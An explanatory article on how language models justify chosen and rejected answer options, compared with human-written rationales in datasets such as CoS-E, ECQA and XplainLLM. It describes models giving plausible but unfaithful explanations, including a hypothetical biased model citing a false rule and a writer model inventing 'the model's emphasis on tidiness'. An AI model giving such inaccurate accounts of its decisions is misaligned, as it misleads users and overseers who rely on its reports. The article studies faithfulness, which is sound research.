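# How language models explain the options they choose and reject, and how those explanations compare with human ones

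## What it means to explain a choice and a rejection

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage word by word. Given a multiple-choice question, it can pick an option and, if asked why, write a few sentences for that option and against the others. Researchers now collect these explanations in bulk and compare them with reasons written by people. How useful this comparison is depends on what the researcher asked for, and even a short question can leave room for confusion.

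Where is a frisbee in play likely to be? The options are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air".

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 such questions, meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. The gold answer here (the option the dataset marks as correct) is "air".

Suppose a model picks "air". If asked to justify the choice, it could fairly reply that people throw frisbees, so the disc spends much of a game in flight. If asked what is wrong with "park", it could fairly reply that a frisbee may be in a park whether or not anyone is playing with it. If asked why it chose "air" rather than "park", it has to address both options, for example by saying that being in flight distinguishes a frisbee in play from one that is lying about, but being in a park does not.

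### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton explains what "rather than" adds to a why-question. A cause can explain why something happened rather than one alternative without explaining why it happened rather than another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine rather than some other country with the same drought. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, adopts Lipton's terms for the two sides of such a question. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that the asker has in mind but that did not happen. A contrastive explanation tells the asker why the fact occurred rather than the foil.

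For Lipton, it is not enough to explain the fact on its own and then point out that it rules out the foil. Fact and foil are often compatible. A frisbee flying over a lawn is in the air, in a park and outside all at once, so showing that it is in the air does not rule out "park". This approach also treats all foils alike, when a good reason against one can be useless against another. For example, a game usually stops when the disc lands on a roof, which is a reason for "air" rather than "roof" but doesn't help explain "air" rather than "park", because the game carries on in a park.

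Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford only if Oxford did not also invite him. Lipton admits that this proposal is too simple as it stands. It leaves open what counts as a counterpart and what to do when the fact and the foil differ in several ways.

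In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) apply much the same standard to questions with fixed options. They say a good contrastive explanation names a difference between the options (peanuts are salty, raisins tend to be sweet), not merely a property of the chosen one. A list of separate refutations can easily fail to do this. Suppose an explanation for choosing "air" says that a park is a place for walks, a roof keeps out the rain, a tree is a plant, and "outside" is vague. Each remark is true or nearly true and sounds like an objection, but the list doesn't show what "air" has that the other options lack. Miller points out that two complete explanations side by side have a similar weakness, because they don't use the foil, which already indicates the part of the decision the asker doesn't understand.

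People often contrast the options without being asked to. Paranjape and colleagues had ten annotators answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers however they liked. The annotators contrasted the two options in 76% of the examples from one dataset and 64% from the other. But the foil was clear because those questions had only two options, whereas a bare "why air?" has four possible foils.

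Guessing which foil a questioner has in mind is a separate skill. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton famously answered that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner had wondered why he robbed at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer the intended foil. They gave about 200 people 15 short scenes, each with three alternatives to what had happened. One group picked the foil they thought the questioner meant. A second group judged what could have happened instead, and a third, who didn't yet know the outcome, judged what would happen next. The first group's picks correlated at 0.82 with the second group's judgments, but at only 0.58 with the third group's.

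Language models did the same task with uneven success. The answer Llama-3.1-70B picked most often matched the human group's most common pick in 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5 scenes, where random guessing would match in about 5. So a model asked only "why?" may give a good answer to a different question from the one the user meant. Naming the rejected option in the request removes that risk.

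### False, or only worse

Calling "park" a wrong answer is somewhat uncomfortable. Many frisbees in play are in parks, and nearly all frisbees in play are outside.

Talmor and colleagues built the dataset in a way that makes such cases likely. Crowd workers started with one concept and three others linked to it by the same relation in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts. For each of the three, they wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not. They then added another option from the same part of the graph and one they made up, which was meant to seem plausible but be easy for a person to dismiss. If the frisbee question started from the relation for where things are found, as its wording suggests, at least four of its five options are places linked to frisbees in ConceptNet.

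Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, measured how plausible people find each answer option when they see it without the others. People rated the options from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Over 125 CommonsenseQA questions, the gold answers averaged 4.23. The second-best option on each question averaged 3.23, slightly above the rating for "plausible", and the worst averaged 1.43. In 22.4% of the questions, the highest-rated option was not the gold answer.

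Rejecting an option can therefore mean either that it is false or that another option is better. "Roof" is close to false, since a frisbee on a roof is usually out of play. "Park" is only worse than "air". The reason for rejecting "roof" would hold whatever the other options were, but "park" would be a reasonable answer if "air" were not on the list. So an explanation for rejecting "park" has to compare it with "air", and a model that dismisses "park" as impossible has made a mistake even when it has chosen correctly.

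In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (2021), Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues had annotators write reasons for and against the options of almost 11,000 CommonsenseQA questions. They asked that each explanation show why the remaining options are "incorrect or not best suited", so annotators could reject an option as wrong or as worse than the answer. Their annotators pointed out, for example, that a frisbee can be in a park whether or not anyone is playing. Models also produce both kinds of rejection. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) found that some rejections only rank the rival below the choice. Small open models gave a contrastive rejection in 20.8% of items unprompted and in 72.5% when a prompt asked for one.

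### Whose answer, and whose explanation

A self-explanation is written by the same model that chose the answer, in this case "air". A human rationale is written by a person and explains why "air" is right, so it is about frisbees rather than anyone's decision. The annotators who worked for Aggarwal and colleagues could see the correct answer before they wrote. This matters when a model gets a question wrong. If it picks "park", its self-explanation will give reasons for "park", while the human rationale will still give reasons for "air". The two texts will then differ first of all because they support different answers.

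A second model can also generate the explanation for a model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems that do this with a text generator trained on explanations written by people. The resulting explanation may read well, but it is not guaranteed to match how the first model reached its answer.

A less obvious case arises when a researcher gives a model the gold answer and asks it to explain that answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separates these requests by whether the model itself chose the gold answer. If it did, the request at least concerns a decision it made. If it chose something else, it is justifying an answer it did not give and has no earlier decision in favour of that answer to describe. The same prompt produces both kinds of text, and a reader usually cannot tell them apart.

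The question "why 'air' rather than 'park'?" can be about frisbees, in which case the answer is that they fly. It can also be about the model. Then the fact is that the model picked "air", the foil is that it might have picked "park", and the difference must lie in the model or its input, such as a word in the question, a pattern in the training text, or perhaps the order of the options. Miller distinguishes the two kinds of answer, using "justification" for one that explains why a decision is good, which need not describe the process that led to it.

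### Correct, plausible, faithful

An explanation is correct if its statements are true and support its verdict on an option. It is plausible if it convinces its reader or sounds like what a person would have written. Palta and colleagues apply "plausible" to answers, but here it describes explanations. An explanation is faithful, in the definition Jacovi and Goldberg use, to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, states that an explanation can be plausible even if it is inaccurate or doesn't reflect what the model did.

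To see how far these can come apart, imagine a model that picks "air" for a silly reason. It has a bias towards the last option in any list, and "air" came last. Here is one explanation it might write:

"Between a throw and a catch, the disc touches almost nothing but nitrogen and oxygen."

This is true, and it does support "air", but most readers would find it baffling as an explanation, and it has no connection with the model's bias. A chemist might find it more plausible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that how convincing an explanation seems depends on who is reading it: technical terms may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

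Now suppose the model writes this instead:

"The official rules count a frisbee as in play only while nobody is holding it."

The explanation is plausible because someone who has never read the rules may well accept it. It is false because in ultimate, the best-known team game with a frisbee, the disc is in play while a player stands holding it. It is also unfaithful because no rule of any game had a part in the model's choice.

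The last candidate is short:

"'Air' was the last option."

The explanation is faithful because it describes exactly what produced the answer. But it is not correct, because it gives no good reason to think that frisbees in play are in the air, and it is not plausible, because no reader would accept it as a reason.

The model got this example right by luck. The same bias would have produced "roof" if "roof" had come last, and the same kind of explanation would have been just as faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that a model can get a question wrong and still explain faithfully how it reached its answer.

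Faithfulness is harder to check than correctness, which we can test against the facts, or plausibility, which people can judge. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot evaluate faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold answers do not help either, because wrong answers have causes too. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation. Researchers have since devised indirect tests, but these rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes the matter as an open validation problem.

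People tend to read a model's explanation as a report of how the model decided. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that explanations in ordinary language give a strong impression of transparency, and they cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because a model writes them by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate access to that process. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help an observer predict how a model will behave, which would be surprising if they had nothing to do with its decisions.

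Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. The harm from the frisbee model would be harder to notice. A reader who believed its explanation about the rules would have some reason to trust the model on the next question about games, and no way of knowing that its answer will depend on which option comes last.

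## Human-written reasons for and against each option

Researchers pay people to write reasons why an option is wrong, such as why a frisbee in play is not in a park, because there is no ready supply of them. The reasons people write depend heavily on the instructions.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to explain the answers in CommonsenseQA. They called the resulting dataset Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). Each worker saw a question, its options and the gold answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, and then wrote a short reply to the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the gold answer from CommonsenseQA, not a model's prediction.

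Only one worker explained each question, and the checks were light. The web page rejected replies that had fewer than four words or only copied the question or an option. Rajani and colleagues later deleted formulaic replies, such as ones saying the answer was the only obvious option, and collected new ones. The prompt asked only about the right answer, but some workers explained it by ruling out the others. The researchers took this as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people to reason about.

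CoS-E's whole explanation for the frisbee question is "A frisbee floats on air." This is more or less true, but it doesn't mention play or explain why "park" is wrong.

### A reason for every option

Aggarwal and colleagues built their dataset, ECQA, partly in response to explanations like this one. They first set out four properties an explanation should have. It should be comprehensive, including every fact needed to explain the answer, even common sense not stated in the question. It should be refutation complete, explaining why each of the other options is wrong or less suitable. It should also be minimal, with nothing irrelevant or redundant, and coherent enough to read as natural prose.

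Checking a paragraph against all four requirements is hard, so Aggarwal and colleagues asked for each explanation both as a list of single facts and as a paragraph. Staff at a private firm wrote the explanations. Each annotator saw the question, the concept it was about, all five options and the correct answer, and then worked through three steps.

1. The annotator wrote positive properties, which are single facts that support the correct answer. For "air", the fact was that a frisbee is a concave plastic disc designed to skim through the air in an outdoor game.
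2. The annotator wrote negative properties, which are single facts that count against the other options. A frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, even when it is not in play. It can be on a roof or in a tree after play.
3. The annotator combined these facts into a free-flowing paragraph, without adding material from the question or the options.

The list was supposed to contain only necessary facts, so removing any one of them should leave some option without its justification or refutation. To make gaps less likely, Aggarwal and colleagues asked for at least one property per option. They also gave all the questions about one concept to the same annotator, which sped up the work and helped prevent contradictions between entries. A separate team at the firm checked the results, and the researchers also made random checks.

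ECQA covers 10,962 questions. The average question has 2.05 positive properties, which support the correct answer, and 4.26 negative properties, or just over one for each of the four other options. Each property is about ten words long. The paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for the explanations in CoS-E.

Three judges then rated 100 samples each, half of them shared. They gave 2 points for satisfactory reasoning, 1 for partial reasoning and 0 for "complete garbage". They gave full marks to the positive properties in 83% of samples and to the negative ones in 67%. So people were worse at explaining why the other options were wrong, even though they knew the answer and their instructions explicitly asked for reasons against those options.

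Some of this gap may arise because a set of negative properties has to reject four options, and one weak reason may be enough to keep it from getting full marks. If nine in ten individual rejections were satisfactory and the failures were random, only about 66% of the sets would contain four good ones. The scores show that people struggle to reject every option well, but a single rejection may be no worse than a single reason for the answer.

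Three other judges compared ECQA and CoS-E explanations for the same samples. They preferred ECQA's overall in 92% of cases and on refutation in 84%. The preference on refutation is unsurprising because CoS-E's annotators weren't asked for refutations. But the judges called both explanations bad at refutation in 14% of cases, twice as often as they called both bad overall.

### "An irrelevant answer"

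One ECQA question asks what people do early in the day. The correct answer is "eat eggs", and the other options include "believe in god" and "skydive". The annotator rejected "believe in god" because it is not restricted to one part of the day, which is a good reason of the same kind as the one against "park". The annotator's explanation for rejecting "skydive" was "Skydive is an irrelevant answer."

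That sentence repeats that the option is wrong without giving a reason, so it could apply to any wrong option for any question. The annotator still kept it in the final paragraph and left out the point about God.

Other annotators dismissed several options at once. In one question, Sally spends money at a store, where most of what she buys is fresh and some is frozen. The correct answer is "buy food", and the other options include "get things" and "pay bills". The annotator concludes that "all the other options are incorrect" because they have nothing to do with spending money to buy something. But people do get things when they spend money in a store. The annotator should have rejected "get things" because it is vaguer than "buy food".

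Another question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the correct answer is "office". The annotator explained that adults don't go to classrooms or schools, "and other options don't have adults". The first reason overlooks teachers, and the second is trivially true because the other options are a desk drawer and a kitchen drawer.

A few examples cannot show how common such sentences are, but they do show that counting properties per option can overstate how many options an explanation deals with, because a blanket dismissal may appear in place of a reason. Models trained on the data also produce these dismissals. Aggarwal and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on ECQA and gave it the question about Sally. Its explanation ended by ruling out all the other options because they were "not a place where sally spent money".

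### Rejecting an option without naming a better one

A competition from the year before ECQA had tried to prevent empty rejections with stricter rules. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, collected 11,997 pairs of similar statements, one sensible and one not. In one pair, John puts a turkey into a fridge in the first statement and an elephant in the second. Competing systems had to identify the nonsensical statement, pick the right reason it made no sense from three options, and write a reason of their own. Each nonsensical statement also had three reasons written by different people, for comparison with the systems' reasons.

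The workers who wrote these reasons saw both statements but were not allowed to mention the sensible one or explain why it made sense. They also could not simply add "not" to the nonsensical statement, correct it, or use a formula such as "XXX is not for YYY". Each reason had to be one sentence that did not begin with "because".

The explanation "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge" follows all these rules and makes its point without mentioning a turkey. "Skydive is an irrelevant answer" would score badly, because the judges rated the competing systems' explanations from 0 to 3 and normally gave 1 to an explanation that only negated or paraphrased the statement.

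These rules work better for statements that make no sense, such as the elephant example, than for answers that are only worse than another option. A nonsensical statement is wrong whatever it is compared with, so an annotator can explain why without mentioning an alternative. An annotator who could not mention "air" would have trouble explaining why "park" is a worse answer.

The rules did not remove every shortcut either. In the training data for the task of picking the right reason from three, words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones. A system could therefore do fairly well by choosing reasons that contained "not", without using any knowledge of the subject.

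### Knowledge or a giveaway

Explanations that people write for a known answer have a similar weakness, because they often contain the answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the rationales in CoS-E and ECQA supply background knowledge or merely leak the correct option.

Researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. About 88% added no background knowledge. Roughly half of these leaked the answer, such as "discount shop retail shop" when the answer was "discount store". The other half neither added background knowledge nor leaked the answer. One worker, asked why a person would like a large house, explained the answer "lots of space" with "This word is most relevant", which at five words was long enough to pass the length check.

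Crowd workers compared the two datasets on 120 questions and found background knowledge far more often in ECQA's rationales (85.8%) than in CoS-E's (30.0%). (The ECQA figure is 88% in the paper's abstract and 93% in its introduction, but the results table adds up to 85.8%.) They judged that 83.3% of ECQA's rationales leaked the answer, compared with 43.3% of CoS-E's. Agreement between workers was only modest, at 0.26 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

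Sun and colleagues also ran two less direct tests, each on 100 questions. In one, people saw the options and the rationale but not the question, and tried to guess the answer. They were right 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E. ECQA rationales reveal the answer more often partly because they argue against four of the five options, which leaves little doubt about the fifth.

The other test measured whether the explanations added knowledge. The researchers wrote competing explanations that only restated the question and options, for example that adults use glue sticks in their offices and do not use them in the other places. People chose which explanation they would give to someone who lacked the background to understand the answer. They preferred ECQA's explanation in 73% of cases and the restatement in 9%, and rejected both in 14%. With CoS-E, they rejected both in 92%.

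Sun and colleagues point out that a leak does no harm to a human reader. An explanation of why "air" is correct would be strange if it avoided the word. A leak becomes a problem when researchers feed rationales to a model and take higher accuracy as proof that the reasoning helped.

ECQA's paragraphs also give away the answer, because they always discuss the correct option first. Sun and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, with rationales for just 5% of the training questions. Given ECQA's rationales at test time, the model answered 94% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 77% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Much of its success had depended on which option the paragraph mentioned first.

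A cleaner test used QuaRTz, a dataset in which each question comes with a general fact that does not give away the answer. One question is whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the fact is that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume. T5 answered 71% of the questions correctly without the facts. It reached 82% with them, but only when every training question came with its fact. When 30% or fewer of the training questions had facts, it scored between 68% and 72%. So a model can use knowledge from written reasons, but the benefit is much smaller and harder to get when those reasons do not reveal the answer.

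### Doctors on exam questions

Common sense may be an awkward subject for explanations because there is often little to say, while medicine gives people more to explain. Every year Spain's health ministry publishes the MIR, the exam doctors take for specialist training, and its correct answers. Volunteer doctors at a site called CasiMedicos write commentaries on the questions to help future candidates.

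*Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams* (Goenaga, Atutxa and colleagues, 2023) turns these commentaries into a dataset. In one question, a 30-year-old woman has found a lump in her breast. The options are an ultrasound, which is the correct answer, a mammogram, an MRI scan, or a check-up in 6 to 12 months. The commentary explains that for patients under 35, doctors start with ultrasound and add a mammogram if there are signs of cancer. They keep MRI for groups such as women with breast implants or a BRCA mutation. A patient who has a recent lump that a doctor can feel, and no earlier scans, should have an ultrasound rather than wait.

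These rejections are good because the reader learns from them when the other option would have been right. An MRI would be the right test for a different patient, such as one with a BRCA mutation, and a student who remembers this can use it if a later question describes such a patient.

Not every commentary is as thorough. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) reports that in a larger version of the dataset, with 622 cases, only 26.7% of the commentaries explain all the options, while 20.5% explain only the correct answer. Around 5% contain no explicit reason for the correct answer. In one of these, a psychiatry resident calls the question simple and wishes the exam would ask something more thought-provoking. The volunteers have no fixed format and do not always have a second reader. Goenaga and colleagues found more systematic commentaries at a private exam academy, MIR Asturias,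 but could not get permission to share them.

Alonso and colleagues also measured how much the doctors' reasons help a model. A fine-tuned version of Mistral, a small open model, answered 68.0% of the 125 English test questions correctly without any commentary. It reached 81.6% with only the reasons against the wrong options and 94.4% with the full commentary. Some of this gain must come from elimination, since the model can infer the answer when a commentary rules out the other four options by number. But Mistral still scored 88.0% when GPT-4 masked phrases such as "this option is false" in the full commentaries, so the doctors' reasons were useful even without most of their verdicts.

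The commentaries occasionally describe how the writer decided, which ECQA's format leaves no room for. One question asks which of five statements about a kidney disease is false. The doctor admits to having doubted the statement that less than a third of patients progress to kidney failure, and to having looked it up. The figure turned out to be about 25%, so the statement was true. The false statement is that patients frequently lose very large amounts of protein in their urine. The doctor concedes that this happens in rare cases, but adds that "in the MIR they do not ask about these rare cases".

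That remark is about exams rather than kidneys, and an experienced candidate would probably choose partly on that basis. It would look out of place in ECQA. But according to *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024), the volunteers work from exams that the ministry has already published with the answers, so the doctor may not have chosen anything.

### Reasons for someone else's choice

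The annotators for CoS-E and ECQA received the answer "air" and wrote reasons for it, instead of choosing an answer themselves. An annotator who would have picked "park" could have written the same explanation, and readers couldn't tell from the dataset.

This probably happened fairly often. In more than a fifth of the questions that Palta and colleagues tested, people gave their highest rating to an option other than the gold answer. ECQA's annotators marked only 32 of nearly 11,000 questions, or about 0.3%, as ambiguous. These figures measure different things, since a question can have a surprising answer without being ambiguous. But the difference suggests that once people know which answer is supposed to be right, they can usually find reasons for it.

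One remedy would be to let people choose first and then ask them why. The explanation would then concern their own decision, but it might still be inaccurate. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, much as the frisbee model favoured the last option. When the shoppers explained their choices, they did not mention position.

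People will even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Most participants explained the choice as if it were theirs. The British Psychological Society reported that their reasons for the swapped faces were no different in emotion, detail or confidence from their reasons for faces they had chosen. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

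In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) dispute how blind the participants were. Participants in the original study reported only 13% of the swaps, but the researchers argue that failing to report a swap is different from failing to notice it. They ran a version on a computer, without sleight of hand, in which 41 people chose between photographs and had eight of their choices swapped. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. Afterwards, when they learned about the swaps and saw all the pairs again, they correctly identified 84%. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't reported, which suggests that they were surprised at the time.

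An earlier experiment also suggests this. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces out of ten and then showed them some of their ratings with three points added or taken away. They missed about 41% of the changes. When they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating only 3% of the time.

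If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the 2005 study implied, but their explanations are no more reliable. Ten participants in the Grassi study never reported a swap during the experiment, and eight of those ten said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. Nine of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One sounded surprised by the first two swaps and then justified them anyway.

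Like these participants, ECQA's annotators were given an answer and argued for it, though they did so openly and not out of politeness or confusion. Their explanations were often good, and are a reasonable standard for how well an answer can be defended. They aren't a standard for honest self-report, because the annotators had no decision of their own to report. A model could match the ECQA explanation for "air" word for word and still have picked "air" because it was the last option.

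## Building a dataset of model explanations

ECQA's annotators explained answers they had not chosen. A researcher building a dataset of model explanations can avoid this by asking a model a question, keeping its answer whether or not it is right, and collecting reasons for that option and against the others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on a large scale in *XplainLLM*. Each of their dataset's 24,204 records has a "why-choose" text about the chosen option and a "why-not-choose" text about the rejected ones, but the model that chose the answer wrote neither text.

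### From a graph to a paragraph

The answers came from RoBERTa-large, an older language model that classifies text but does not write it, and Llama-3-8B, a small open model that does write. Chen and colleagues trained both models on CommonsenseQA's training questions and connected both to ConceptNet, the graph of everyday facts on which those questions are based. They produced each explanation in six steps.

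1. A program finds the concepts from the question and its options in ConceptNet, along with other concepts up to two links away. It scores each concept's relevance with the help of the language model and keeps the top 200.
2. A graph attention network, which is a neural network that works on linked items, passes information between neighbouring concepts. It does this five times, and each time it gives some neighbours more weight than others. These weights are called attention.
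3. The system combines the result with the language model's own representation of the question and picks an answer.
4. The program ranks the concepts by attention and stores the top 50 as "reason-elements".
5. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4-turbo receives the question, the options, the chosen option and the highest-ranked reason-elements, and writes the why-choose text. It then receives that text and the remaining options, and writes the why-not-choose text.
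6. People review both texts and send back any that contain errors for the writer model to revise.

The attention that concept i gives to its neighbour j is:

αᵢⱼ = exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σₗ exp(s(hᵢ, hₗ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are lists of numbers that describe the two concepts, and s is a learned function that scores how relevant j is to i. The sum runs over all of i's neighbours, so the weights add up to 1. If "frisbee" had three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

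The probability of answer a to question q is:

P(a | q) ∝ exp(f(H, h, α))

H is the language model's representation of the text, h is the final output of the graph network, and α stands for its attention weights. A small neural network, f, turns all three into one score. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system calculates the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the total.

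The why-choose texts average 95 words and the why-not-choose texts 86, or about 21 words for each rejected option.

### "The model's emphasis on tidiness"

One question asks what parents tell a child to do on the weekend. The answer labeled correct is "go out to play", but the system chose "clean room". Its five highest-ranked reason-elements were "place_baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors".

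The writer model wrote that "subway" could symbolise daily routines and so point to regular tasks like cleaning a room, and that "ups" might relate to picking things up. It then rejected "go out to play" as unrelated to "the model's emphasis on tidiness".

There is no evidence that the model had any such emphasis. The idea comes from the why-choose text, where the writer needed something to connect baseball with a clean room. The two prompts make this kind of invention likely. The first is a request to explain why each reason-element supports the chosen option, with no allowance for replying that one doesn't. The second is a request for rejections based on the first text, so a mistake in that text can spread to all four rejections. The second prompt also includes no information about how the system scored the rejected options.

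In another record, Lucy is upset that John cannot express affection, and the system correctly chose "unfeeling" to describe how she sees him. The five reason-elements included "abiogenesis", the origin of life from non-living matter. The explanation states that the elements "seem unrelated at first", then uses three of them, but not abiogenesis.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked 100 records for an earlier version of *XplainLLM* and found irrelevant reason-elements in 31 of them. They appeared in 27% of the records where the system had answered correctly and 42% of those where it had not.

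### What the raters could see

Three experts in language processing and 50 crowd workers rated 20 explanations. They marked statements such as "This is a good explanation" with 1 for disagree, 2 for neutral or 3 for agree. According to the formula in the 2023 version, each score is the rating divided by three, so the lowest possible score is 0.33 and a neutral rating scores 0.67. The experts' scores averaged 0.93 over seven such statements and the crowd workers gave 0.87 for overall quality, but both scores would be lower on a scale that started at zero.

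The crowd workers rated the system's explanations lower when its answer was wrong. Explanations of correct answers scored 0.91 for understandability and 0.87 for accuracy. Explanations of wrong answers scored 0.74 for understandability and 0.64, slightly below neutral, for accuracy.

"Accuracy" here meant that the explanation accurately reflected the AI model's decision-making. The raters could not check this, because they saw only the question, the options, the prediction and the explanation. A faithful explanation should score equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, so the lower scores for wrong answers may show only that people find reasons for a wrong answer less convincing. The explanations of wrong answers may instead have been less faithful, since they more often relied on irrelevant elements. Twenty explanations are too few to tell. If about a quarter of the answers were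 wrong, as in the 100 records checked earlier, the lower scores come from around five explanations.

Chen and colleagues found that people put more trust in explanations they understood better, with a correlation of 0.71. But the questionnaire described the lowest rating for trust and the lowest for understanding in exactly the same words, as an unclear or convoluted explanation. The expert scores and the main crowd scores match those in the 2023 version, when the dataset covered only RoBERTa-large and the texts were about a third shorter, so they probably don't apply to the explanations for Llama-3-8B.

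GPT-4-turbo also scored the explanations for faithfulness, giving 1 out of 5 to the one about the clean room and 4 out of 5 to the one that mentioned abiogenesis. Its input included the reason-elements and the text, but no information about the internal workings of the system it was judging.

In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues gave the why-choose texts to GPT-3.5, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 72.3% to 75.0%. They concluded that one model's understanding of a decision could transfer to another. But a why-choose text names the option that the system chose, and the system was right 77.3% of the time, so GPT-3.5 could have improved by copying those choices. Sun and colleagues found the same problem with human rationales.

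### Whose decision the records explain

Chen and colleagues compare XplainLLM with three other explanation datasets and list it as the only one that explains why the model did not choose the other options. They mark ECQA as having no "why not" part, which overlooks ECQA's negative properties. They also mark XplainLLM as matching the model's reasoning, which is harder to verify.

The explanations are of answers that Llama-3-8B and a graph network choose together. Without the graph network, Llama-3-8B might choose differently, and the dataset would not explain that choice. GPT-4-turbo, which has no part in the decision, then describes it based on a few words.

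Those words may not have mattered much either. Attention measures how a concept's weight is divided among its neighbours, not how much each neighbour affects the answer. By the formula above, a concept's only neighbour gets a weight of 1, however irrelevant it is. A researcher could delete "subway" from the graph and run the system again to test whether it influenced the choice of "clean room". The design makes this kind of counterfactual edit unusually easy, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

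The ratings also didn't include human-written explanations. ECQA covers most of the same questions, so the raters could have scored its paragraphs alongside the new ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 0.87 is better or worse than a person would score.

The reason-elements have one advantage over a self-explanation: they come from a part of the system that helped produce the answer, and the dataset stores them in order, so other researchers can still test them. But to study what a model says about its own choices, researchers need the same model to choose and explain. They then no longer need the graph or the second writer, but must still make several decisions about how to ask for the explanation.

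### Answer first or reasons first

A language model writes from left to right, so reasons it gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. If it gives its reasons first, they can influence it, but the model may then choose an option it would not have chosen without writing them first.

Even a request for reasons can have this effect. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. One version of the prompt asked for only "A" or "B", another for the letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", and a third for the letter "plus a brief mathematical explanation". Each model answered every version ten times.

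The wording of the prompt affected which gambles the models chose. When the prompt asked for a sentence of explanation, most models moved towards the gamble with the higher average payoff. Surprisingly, asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. The effects were larger in conversational models than in reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but two of the open reasoning models shifted noticeably when asked for mathematics.

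Ge and colleagues point out that they did not separate deciding before explaining from explaining before deciding. Their three pairs of gambles are also very different from questions about frisbees. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that asking a model to explain its answer leaves the answer unchanged.

The safest procedure is to ask for the answer alone, store it, and only then ask for reasons in the same conversation. That way, the request for reasons is not in the model's context when it chooses. A separate run can ask for reasons first, and the record should show whether the choice changed. A reasoning model may produce pages of working before its visible answer, so the answer comes first only in the reply. The dataset should include that working too if the model's provider makes it available.

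### Hiding the gold answer

Researchers sometimes show a model the correct answer to get good explanations for training. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a small open model, write a rationale and an answer for each CommonsenseQA question. When the answer was wrong, they marked the correct option in the prompt and had the model try again. They then trained the model on the rationales that led to correct answers and repeated the process. Its accuracy reached 72.5%, about the same as that of a model 30 times its size.

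Before training, Zelikman and colleagues removed the hint from the stored prompt, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". This makes sense for teaching a model to reason towards the right answer, but it would be a serious problem in a dataset of self-explanations because it would hide which explanations concern the model's own choice. The filter for correct answers would also remove every explanation of a wrong answer.

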